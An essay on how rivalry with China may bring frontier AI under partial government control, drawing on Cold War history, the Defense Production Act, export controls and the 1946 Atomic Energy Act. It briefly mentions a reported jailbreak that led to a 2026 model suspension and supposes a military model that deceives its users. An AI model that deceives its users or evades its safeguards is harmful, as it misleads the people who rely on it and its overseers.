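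Thierer supports the point about politicians with the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled American airline routes and prices. President Jimmy Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of the board, and Kahn decided that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it. This is a good argument against a permanent AI regulator that protects the largest companies. It is less relevant to national security, where officials may accept slower innovation to keep a technology away from a rival.

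Thierer argues about what the government should do, which may differ from what it will do. Some of his own examples give reason to doubt that it will show restraint. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. Senior Trump administration officials have reportedly held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about the government taking shares in them. In a year, the administration obtained stakes or special voting rights in about a dozen companies, including Intel and U.S. Steel.

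Organised groups also oppose government control. *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* (NetChoice), published by a technology industry association, is a critique of federal stakes in private companies. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, argued against presuming that a new technology needs new government controls. Friedberg would expect groups like these to resist. But in the 1950s presidents and budget directors often sided with such groups, and an administration that collects shares in private companies has less of the self-restraint he found in Eisenhower's.

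Another argument for private development is that AI does not resemble the atomic bomb. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares AI with electricity. Armies cannot fight without electric power, but private inventors and companies spread it, and governments remained customers. A commenter replied that a rival could steal a model's weights, the most valuable part of an AI system, whereas electricity had no single part that a spy could carry off. This objection holds as long as stolen weights give a rival something it could not soon build itself.

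Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also criticizes nuclear comparisons, which she finds throughout government. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons does find the comparison helpful in one respect, because just as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, the heads of a few AI companies can decide alone to release models that might eventually help people do enormous harm. She wants to give the government time to deal with such dangers. She therefore warns against copying nuclear policy, but her article offers little support for leaving the decisions to the companies.

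### Why resistance may be weaker this time

Each of the failed measures in Friedberg's cases would have visibly burdened many people, whereas government control of frontier AI mostly would not. Higher taxes would have affected most households, and universal training every family with a healthy son. Dispersal threatened jobs in whole regions. Members of Congress heard objections from their voters.

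A leading AI laboratory employs thousands of people, and investors and large technology companies pay for most of its computers. A president who wanted control over its work would not have to draft anyone and might not need new taxes. The government paid for most of its Intel shares with grants it had already promised, and it got its special rights in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the firm. According to Thierer, officials then used those rights to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

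Secret projects can also avoid the public arguments that Friedberg's explanation depends on. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

Some of the old resistance could return in another form. Data centres need land and a lot of electricity, so a government programme to build them would affect many communities, much as dispersal did. A few companies may also resist more effectively than millions of taxpayers. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot to lose organise more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little. But AI companies might instead use their influence to seek a profitable role in a government programme, as weapons manufacturers did.

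### Whether private money would protect the laboratories

One argument for this view is that private capital restrains the government from taking over AI companies. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. The leading AI companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, so a president who wanted to buy even one at its market price would have to ask Congress for a huge sum. If the government tried to seize a company for less, pension funds and other shareholders would object, and the company could challenge the seizure in court.

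The government would also struggle to replace the companies. During the Cold War it had its own arsenals and shipyards, but it has almost no equivalent in AI. Companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies. Officials who took over a laboratory would need its staff to stay, but the staff could find well-paid work elsewhere.

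The historian Adam Tooze sees private finance as the main difference between AI and the Manhattan Project. In *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), he repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash, whereas stopping the AI boom might. Tooze worries that this makes it hard to slow down. The fear of a crash should also discourage a president from any takeover that would frighten investors. But if the boom collapsed by itself, the companies might ask for public money, and the government could demand shares or control in return.

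These are strong reasons to doubt that Washington will buy the AI companies, but much weaker reasons to think that the companies will keep control over how their models behave. A customer can decide a great deal about a product without owning the company that makes it. A private company made the M-16 rifle, for example, but the army changed the gunpowder in its cartridges, and in 1967 a House subcommittee blamed that decision for rifles jamming in Vietnam. An AI company that depended on military contracts could be in a similar position if the Defense Department asked it to remove a limit from a model.

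Truman's dispersal policy is a more hopeful precedent for the companies, because most manufacturers stayed where they were even though he threatened to withhold contracts and materials. But Truman faced thousands of firms and the regions that depended on them, while a president today would face about five companies, all of which need advanced chips.

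## The view that control will be partial, secret and shared with companies

On a third view of where rivalry with China leads, the AI companies stay private, but the government gains a large say in whom they employ, who may use their models and when they release them. The government may not need to own five companies if the president can put pressure on them. The public would see little of this control, because officials would act through classified contracts, confidential letters and private threats. Of the three views, this one comes closest to the garrison state Lasswell described in 1962, which kept the outward forms of democracy.

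### The institutions the Cold War left behind

Hogan's *A Cross of Iron* traces how officials built the institutions of the Cold War state, including their struggles to unify the armed forces and harness science for military purposes. The main law, the National Security Act of 1947, created the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Council and what became the Department of Defense. According to Stuart's *Creating the National Security State* (2008), this network of institutions dominated American foreign and defence policy for the next sixty years.

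Congress knew it was taking a risk and wrote safeguards into the Act. It gave the CIA no police powers and barred anyone who had been an active officer in the previous ten years from becoming secretary of defence. Congress soon weakened these safeguards. In 1949 it let the CIA spend money without the usual public accounts, and in 1950 it waived the ten-year rule so that General George Marshall could run the Defense Department.

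In April 1950 a small group of officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department finished NSC-68, a secret report in which they urged President Truman to build up the armed forces rapidly against the Soviet Union. They did not estimate the cost. George Kennan, the diplomat who had first argued for containing Soviet power, thought the report exaggerated Soviet capabilities and treated a political struggle as mainly military, according to the Peace Economy Project, a campaign group. The Korean War began in June, and Truman approved the build-up. Congress still had to vote for the money, and voters could see that the war was real. But voters could not read the argument that officials had accepted before the war, because NSC-68 stayed secret until 1975.

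President Dwight Eisenhower gave two warnings about this system in his farewell address on 17 January 1961. The famous one was about the "military-industrial complex", his name for the combination of a huge military establishment and a large arms industry. In the passage the Claremont Review of Books quotes, he warned against its unwarranted influence, "whether sought or unsought". Such influence can arise without a plot, because generals who want weapons and companies that sell them will ask Congress for the same things.

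Eisenhower's second warning was that federal money could come to dominate the country's scholars, and that a government contract would replace curiosity as the reason for doing science. He also feared the opposite, that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". The leading AI companies could make both fears come true, because they employ many of the best researchers in their field and also sell to the armed forces.

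### Soft nationalization

Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024) applied a similar idea to AI. They expect the American government to respond to each new security worry by taking a little more control over AI companies, and to buy or seize them only as a last resort. They list thirteen groups of measures. Some would let officials monitor or manage a company, or limit its research, customers and computing power. Others would restrict where its staff may work and what they may publish, or give the government shares and part of the profits.

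Together, these measures could give the government something close to ownership. An owner can normally choose managers, hire staff, decide what to sell and to whom, and keep the profits. Each measure gives the government part of one of these rights. If shareholders lost most of them, the company would remain private mainly in that they would still bear its losses.

Cheng and Katzke think the cost and American politicians' belief in private competition make full nationalization unlikely. One reader objected that these reasons apply to ordinary technologies, and that a government sufficiently frightened of superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. Cheng and Katzke answered that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, for example over cyberattacks or weapons, and can get them without taking ownership. They also expect politicians to take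 several years to become as worried as AI researchers, which would leave time for smaller measures first.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, concludes that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States. It predicts three stages, in which officials first require reports and tests, then gain a say over releases and customers, and finally bring companies into classified development and get priority use of their computers.

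The prediction of soft nationalization is hard to prove wrong because almost any rule for AI companies, including ordinary cybersecurity requirements, can count as a step towards it. A stricter test is whether a company can refuse something that security officials want and still keep operating. That depends largely on what the law lets those officials do.

An imaginary company has 1,000 employees, 200 of whom are foreign nationals without permanent residence. It trains and runs its models in a cloud provider's data centres, sells access to the public and has a contract with the Defense Department.

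### The Defense Production Act

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains each of the powers in the Defense Production Act of 1950. The government regularly uses the priority power, and could use it to make the imaginary company serve the Defense Department before its other customers. The government could also place a priority order with the cloud provider, which might delay the company's own training runs.

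Under other parts of the Act, the president can make a company accept a contract and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but have rarely used it since. The Act also lets the government demand information, a power President Joe Biden used to require AI companies to report on their training runs and safety tests.

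Courts have not settled whether the president can use the Act to order a product that a company does not make. The regulations normally let a company refuse such an order, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. This matters if the Defense Department wants a model without its limits, as it did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Some limits, such as a ban on using the model in autonomous weapons, exist only in a contract. Officials could argue that dropping these means buying the same product on different terms, and Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours them. Removing limits that come from training would mean retraining the model, which looks much more like ordering a new product and might also violate the company's freedom of speech. The Act therefore gives officials a better claim to decide how they use a model than what values its developers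 train into it.

The sections of the Act that might have let the president seize a company have expired, according to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, so Ackerman's plan to use it for confiscation would need a new law. Most of the rest was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it to 11 December in a stopgap funding law, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, and will have to act again by then to keep it in force.

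A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but allow priority orders only in a declared emergency or disaster, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. The president could declare the national emergency himself, which weakens the limit.

The government can also use the Act to offer money. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for this and its other programmes under the Act in the 2027 financial year, more than twice what the Congressional Research Service counts in appropriations since 2020. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilization into a general tool for subsidizing favoured industries. Some senators share part of this concern, and Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape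 Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate defence panel in June proposed an oversight board and other limits on the Pentagon's direct investments in companies.

### Export controls and foreign staff

Export controls can affect people who never leave the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt. If the Commerce Department controlled the imaginary company's model weights, its 200 foreign employees would need licences to work with them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that had worried the government.

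The department can impose a control overnight by sending a company a confidential "is informed" letter. It has done so fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a publicly released version of the same model.

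Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The models were unavailable for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

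The imaginary company would face the same problem with its public product unless it had checked its users' nationality. But the government's legal case for such an order is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that handing over model weights is probably an export, but a customer who types a question receives the answer and not the weights. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

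Officials could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. In response, the essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A determined engineer can reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

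A customer challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted it a week later. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review procedures, which makes such orders harder for a company to challenge. The company also loses business while it waits.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Congress does not have to approve the block. Redwood Research argues that this power would be enough to stop an AI company from moving abroad, because the president could freeze the transfer of its money and model weights, and no large bank or cloud provider would dare to help. If the company had a Saudi investor or rented a data centre in Norway, the president could block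 those dealings too.

This power depends on a foreign connection, so it is poorly suited to controlling how an American company trains a model for American customers. Congress has also barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films, and a company could argue that a model's answers count as such materials. The Supreme Court has struck down the core of the emergency tariffs that Trump imposed under the same Act. Redwood Research thinks the ruling changes little for AI because tariffs are taxes, whereas the law was written to block transactions.

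### Clearances and secret contracts

The Defense Department can control the imaginary company more quietly through security clearances, because the company has agreed to work for it. A contractor that handles secrets needs a clearance for its premises, and its senior managers and the staff on the project need personal clearances. The government normally grants personal clearances only to citizens, so the secret work would exclude all 200 foreign researchers, along with any American the government refused to clear. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges rarely question a refusal.

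The contract also specifies what the company must keep secret. If government testers found that the military version of a model deceived its users, they could classify the result. The company's safety researchers might then be unable to read about a fault in a model they had helped to build, and the chief executive could not discuss it with a board member who lacked a security clearance.

In general, officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. The company's independent research falls outside this system, apart from special rules for nuclear information and secrecy orders on inventions. The company can also turn down the contract, but this gets harder as military work brings in more of its income. It may also not want to offend the department, which can divert its cloud provider's computers to other uses.

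None of these powers clearly lets an official write a model's values. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, observes that a possible power can be enough for officials to get a result through "consultation without invoking the law". For example, a company waiting for export licences for 200 researchers might agree to change how its model behaves without an order that a newspaper could publish or a judge could strike down.

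### Whether the companies steer the agencies

Companies may also influence the government, because an agency often depends on them to tell it when to use its powers. The warning about Fable 5 in June reportedly came from Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of AI. The imaginary company's provider could likewise report it to the government or decline to host a model. Amazon had money at stake in Anthropic's success, so the episode is better evidence that officials rely on companies for information than that one company used officials to hurt another.

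Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, explain why this dependence is hard to escape. A government needs private experts because they know more than its own staff, but strict control makes those experts less useful, for instance by slowing their work. Rapid technical change pushes governments to leave companies alone, while strong rivalry with other countries pushes them to take control. When both pressures are strong, Johansen and Kruck expect governments to impose binding rules, with penalties, on companies that stay private. They do not expect any arrangement to last, because each one leaves officials unhappy with either the companies' performance or their own lack of control. Their study of autonomous weapons found that the United States had moved through four approaches over several decades.

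In June 2026 Washington changed course much faster than that. The White House had chosen voluntary reviews of new models only ten days before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. The military was also slow to give up Anthropic's products. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, he gave the armed forces six months to stop using them, according to Lawfare.

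Personal ties are harder to interpret. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. He could help the intelligence agencies influence the company, help the company win their business, or do both, without anyone acting improperly.

The companies seem to have the most influence over general rules, where they can lobby together and officials need their advice. A single company that has fallen out with the government is much weaker, because officials can turn to its competitors. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is a reason to doubt that companies will protect each other from pressure.

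Foreign customers may restrain Washington more. Any business outside the United States that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight, and The Cairo Review warns that such interventions make Chinese open models more attractive, because Washington cannot switch them off. An administration that wants American AI to win the race has to worry about losing those customers. That concern may discourage sudden public shutdowns, but it gives officials no reason to avoid pressure that customers never hear about.

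## Who controlled American atomic research, 1945 to 1954

Nuclear weapons are the one new technology that the United States has put under state control from the start. They were the main exception to Friedberg's account of a government that bought its arms from private firms, so atomic research is the closest American test of Lasswell's hypothesis. In August 1945 the army ran nearly all of this research through the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Over the next nine years, generals, scientists and politicians fought over who would decide what to build, what to publish and whom to employ.

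### The campaign against the army's bill

In 1945 two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted a law to govern atomic energy in peacetime. President Truman asked Congress on 3 October to pass it quickly. The May-Johnson bill, named after its two sponsors, would have created a commission with custody of all atomic plants, materials and technical information. A full-time administrator and deputy would have run the work. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that military officers could have held both jobs in some circumstances. Anyone who broke the commission's security rules could have faced ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

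Representative Andrew May of Kentucky, one of the sponsors, allowed a single day of hearings, on 9 October. General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project, and Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, testified for the bill. Most of the project's scientists had said little in public since Hiroshima because the War Department had asked them to keep quiet, but the bill led them to speak out. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the bomb project, went to Washington with others to lobby Congress. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. By the end of October, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists.

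The scientists in the movement were mostly young and had no official standing. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) reports that only six of the 23 delegates at the federation's Washington office that November were 35 or older. Laboratory leaders who already advised the government stayed out of the movement, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who accepted the bill with some misgivings. The army could therefore truthfully say that some of the country's leading physicists were on its side.

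The young scientists made their best argument in a petition from groups in Chicago and Oak Ridge. It warned that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism", because its security rules could hide the policies that people might want to criticize. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large federation of trade unions, supported them. May added a second day of hearings on 18 October. His committee still approved the bill, but Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, held it up in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year. The scientists had stopped the bill in less than three months, although it began with the backing of the president, the army and their own former bosses.

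### The McMahon bill and the Vandenberg amendment

Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a replacement bill on 20 December. It would have created a commission of five full-time civilians with custody of the bombs. Groves objected to its weak security provisions and the small role it gave the military, and he wanted soldiers to have custody of the weapons.

In February 1946 newspapers reported that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring interested in atomic secrets, which helped the army's case. On 12 March McMahon's committee voted 6 to 1, with McMahon against, for an amendment by Vandenberg to create a military board. The board could have reviewed any commission action it thought affected national defence, and appealed to the president. Scientists and their allies protested again, and within weeks Vandenberg accepted a narrower version that covered only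 "military applications" of atomic energy.

Under the final law, the board became the Military Liaison Committee, which could make recommendations but could not block decisions itself. If it objected to a decision, it had to persuade the secretary of war or of the navy, both civilians, to take the matter to the president. But the commission had to consult the committee on every matter that the committee considered related to military applications, so officers kept a good deal of influence over what counted as military.

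The Senate passed the bill on 1 June without a recorded vote. Supporters of greater military control and secrecy had more success in the House. On 19 July the House voted 99 to 94 to remove a provision for sharing information on industrial uses with other countries, as the Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946) reported. It also added a military representative to the commission, and passed the amended bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. In the negotiations that followed, the senators insisted on an all-civilian commission and the House gave way, according to Time. Vandenberg, who had proposed the military board in March, led the senators. The House got more of what it wanted on secrecy, and the final Act banned exchanges of information on industrial uses with other nations until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

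Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for full civilian control, told the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, that it was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" (*Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*).

### What the 1946 Act put under state control

Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the president appointed the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission with the Senate's approval and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission could make bombs only with the president's consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians gave the commission scientific advice. Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine members from each house, and no more than five of the nine from each house could belong to the same party.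 The commission had to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", so at least 18 elected politicians had a legal right to know what the commission was doing.

The state's economic control was almost complete. No private person could own fissionable material (the plutonium or enriched uranium needed for a bomb) or a plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. But contractors operated the commission's installations. They employed more than 50,000 people, while the project the commission took over had about 5,000 direct employees. The University of California managed Los Alamos, and General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state. Scientists at these sites had ordinary jobs and could leave them.

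Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, note the irony that some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had long fought big government, championed this monopoly. They attribute its wide acceptance to the habits of the Manhattan Project and to fear of the Soviet Union. This is a difficulty for Friedberg's argument, which largely credits American hostility to state power with keeping the government small. The monopoly was also easier to accept because it took almost nothing from anyone. The government had paid for the whole industry, so in 1946 there were no private nuclear companies with factories and shareholders to defend, whereas AI today has such companies.

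The Act's rules on information were stricter still. In ordinary classification, an official decides to make a government document secret. Congress instead defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except data the commission had judged safe to publish. The definition applied no matter who had produced the information or paid for the work, so a physicist working alone at home who thought of a better way to make plutonium would have created restricted data. People later called this rule "born secret", and in 1979 the government used it to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

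*US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, describes McMahon's original bill as strongly committed to research and openness, and the heavy penalties for disclosure as a late change that thwarted some of the scientists' aims. A person who disclosed restricted data with reason to believe it would help a foreign nation could go to prison for ten years. If the aim was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death. The FBI had to investigate a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before that person could see restricted data. The campaigners had won on who sat on the commission but largely lost on secrecy, which they had warned would put the commission beyond criticism.

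### The hydrogen bomb

The commission's civilian advisers faced their hardest decision after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Some American physicists and officials wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and might be a thousand times more powerful than an atomic bomb. In a memorandum published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told Truman that a single hydrogen bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

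The General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, with Oppenheimer in the chair, and heard from witnesses including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer (General Advisory Committee, 1949). All eight members present advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them thought the United States should never build one, because the dangers to mankind would "wholly outweigh any military advantage" (Oppenheimer, 1949, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*). Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates, called the weapon evil in any light. They wanted Truman to tell the world so and to invite other countries to give it up too. The committee also argued that if the Soviet Union built the weapon first, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with.

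Three of the five commissioners agreed with their advisers in opposing the hydrogen bomb, and two did not. The Joint Chiefs wanted it, as did McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee and wrote to Truman several times to press for it. McMahon had done more than any other senator to keep atomic energy out of military control, but most of the scientists who had supported him in that effort could not accept a weapon this large.

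Truman asked three civilians to advise him on the hydrogen bomb: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. They met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, but Truman cut him off to ask whether the Russians could build the bomb. His advisers said yes, and he approved the programme.

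The generals got the decision they wanted, but an elected president made it, on the recommendation of a civilian committee and after listening to people on both sides. That is good evidence against a crude version of Lasswell's theory. But Truman's question suggests that rivalry had largely settled the matter for him, regardless of who advised him. Very few Americans could have argued with him, because the public knew little about the debate beyond press leaks and the committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s.

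In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, first director of the country's second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, concluded that the committee's advice against developing the hydrogen bomb had been basically correct. Unlike Truman, he could compare the American and Soviet programmes with hindsight. Both governments began serious work on the weapon at about the same time, so American restraint might not have produced Soviet restraint. But York thought the United States could have waited and still been safe even if the Soviet Union did not wait.

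### Who held the bombs

In July 1948 the armed forces asked for custody of the finished weapons, and Truman refused. The Korean War weakened civilian custody. An official chronology attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* shows that some bombs without their nuclear parts went to bases in Britain in August 1950, and others went to American ships and more overseas bases over the next two years. On 6 April 1951, with China now fighting in Korea, Truman ordered the commission to give the air force the nuclear cores for nine bombs. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, calls this "a break in civilian custody".

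In September 1952, Truman agreed to a general rule that the Defense Department would have custody of all the bombs kept abroad and those it needed to have ready at home, while the commission kept the rest. Military custody expanded under President Eisenhower until the armed forces held almost every weapon in the stockpile.

Custody is different from permission to use a weapon, as The President and the Bomb stresses. Officers still needed authority from the president, given directly or in advance. But most of the weapons had no electronic locks until the 1960s, so a commander who held complete bombs could have used them without that authority. In Lasswell's terms, the president kept authority over the weapons but lost some control of them. Congress never voted on the change. The 1946 Act already allowed the president to deliver weapons to the armed forces "from time to time", and two presidents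 used that clause to undo most of the original arrangement.

### Loyalty and clearances

The scientists' movement was losing its influence in the same years. Drueding found that from 1947, scientists who had taken part in it or in left-wing politics had more and more trouble getting the security clearances their work required. The best-known case was Edward Condon's. Condon, a physicist who ran the National Bureau of Standards, had advised McMahon's committee while it prepared the 1946 Act. The House Committee on Un-American Activities accused him of associating with spies. Nobody proved anything against him, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career.

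The campaigners began to police themselves. Willie Higinbotham, who ran the federation's Washington office, met FBI agents weekly in a coffee shop and told them about another campaign group that the bureau suspected of communist ties, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine*. Members received memos instructing them to keep their political opinions separate from scientific facts. By 1950, financial and political troubles had mostly shut the movement down.

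Few people lost their jobs for disloyalty. Truman created a loyalty programme for the whole federal workforce in March 1947, and by early 1953 officials had checked about 4.7 million people and dismissed or turned away about 560. Several thousand more resigned or withdrew their applications during an investigation. These figures cover all federal jobs, not just scientific ones, and they do not measure how many scientists avoided signing a petition or seeing a friend because they expected the FBI to ask about it.

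Oppenheimer's case made the risk plain to everyone in the field. In November 1953 William Borden, who had been executive director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950), wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Oppenheimer had never hidden his past ties to communist friends and relatives, and the army had cleared him in 1943 despite them. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from secret information. In December the commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent him a list of charges. Nichols, a retired general, had been one of Groves's chief assistants in the Manhattan Project. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's associations, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman approved it.

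A board of three civilians heard Oppenheimer's case in private from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The government's lawyer used secret documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers, who had no clearances, could not read. The FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with those lawyers and passing reports to Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance. The majority said his conduct over the hydrogen bomb had been disturbing. On 29 June, a day before his clearance would have expired anyway, the commission upheld the result by 4 votes to 1, with the physicist Henry Smyth dissenting.

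The commission's majority cited defects of character and associations as its reasons for denying Oppenheimer a security clearance, and denied that it was punishing him for his advice. It had some grounds for criticizing his character, because he had admitted lying to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the army and the commission had known about that for years and had continued to employ him. The difference by 1954 was that he had given unwelcome advice and that Strauss, who had wanted the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was in charge. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

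The civilian commission that Oppenheimer's younger colleagues had campaigned for in 1945 took away his access to secret papers, and no court reviewed the decision. He did not go to prison, he kept his job as head of a research institute in Princeton, and he could still write and lecture, but any serious criticism of nuclear policy had to rest on the papers he could no longer read.

### Who paid for physics

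Most physicists did not build weapons, but military money reached them too. Before the war the federal government paid for about a fifth of American research and development. By 1953 it paid for more than half, mostly for defence. In the 1949 financial year the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied 96 per cent of federal money for university research in the physical sciences, according to the historian Daniel Kevles in *The Physicists*.

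One reason was that Congress took five years to create a civilian alternative. Bush had proposed a national research foundation in July 1945, but Truman vetoed a version in 1947 because it gave the president too little control. In 1949 the House Rules Committee blocked another version despite pressure from Truman and prominent scientists, as the Federation of American Scientists complained in its *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949). Congress finally created the National Science Foundation in May 1950 and gave it only $3.5 million for its first full year. Meanwhile, the navy's research office had been spending about $20 million a year at some 200 universities.

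The Atomic Energy Commission could have provided civilian money for basic research, but it was cautious about such research at first. Hewlett and Duncan describe an angry letter sent to Lilienthal in 1948 by Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for the McMahon bill. Ridenour blamed the commission's failings on a reluctance to upset "ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces". If he was right, the commission was deferring to the military without being ordered to.

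Historians disagree about how this money affected physics. In a 1987 article on quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser, Paul Forman argued that military support had redirected American physics towards techniques and devices useful to the armed forces. He thought physicists believed they were following their own curiosity but overestimated how much of the agenda was theirs. Kevles objected in 1990 that Forman was assuming physics would have followed some truer course without the military, and that nobody can say what that course would have been. Kevles argued that physics is what physicists choose to do, and that they had helped design the system that paid them. The system also supported a great deal of unclassified research on subjects with no obvious use in war, such as particle physics.

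The maser, which amplifies microwaves and was a forerunner of the laser, fits both accounts. Charles Townes and his students built the first one in 1954, in a Columbia University laboratory that all three armed services supported. Townes had thought of it in 1951 while in Washington for a meeting of a navy committee on very short radio waves. The navy wanted new sources of these waves. Townes also wanted them for studying molecules, and nobody told him how to proceed.

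Forman seems more convincing about which fields grew, and Kevles about what individual physicists did within them. Together, their accounts are close to what Lasswell expected of a garrison state in 1941, that it would leave scientists free to look for new methods within a framework set by others. This arrangement also occurs in countries that are nothing like garrison states, since anyone who pays for research influences its direction. American physics around 1950 was unusual in that almost all of its federal patrons had the same purpose.

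### The 1954 Act

The government began to loosen its monopoly two months after the ruling on Oppenheimer. Eisenhower wanted to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy abroad, and electricity companies wanted to build reactors, which the 1946 Act made almost impossible. The 1954 Act let private firms own reactors and use the government's nuclear fuel under licence.

Most of the bill's opponents were members of Congress who preferred publicly owned power, and they filibustered in the Senate for almost two weeks. They feared that the few companies with government contracts would patent the important inventions and dominate the industry. On 13 August the Senate voted 48 to 41 to reject the version negotiated by the two houses, according to Voteview's *83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 242* (1954). The negotiators then restored a rule that could make companies share important patents for five years,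 and both houses accepted the result. Eisenhower signed the bill on 30 August.

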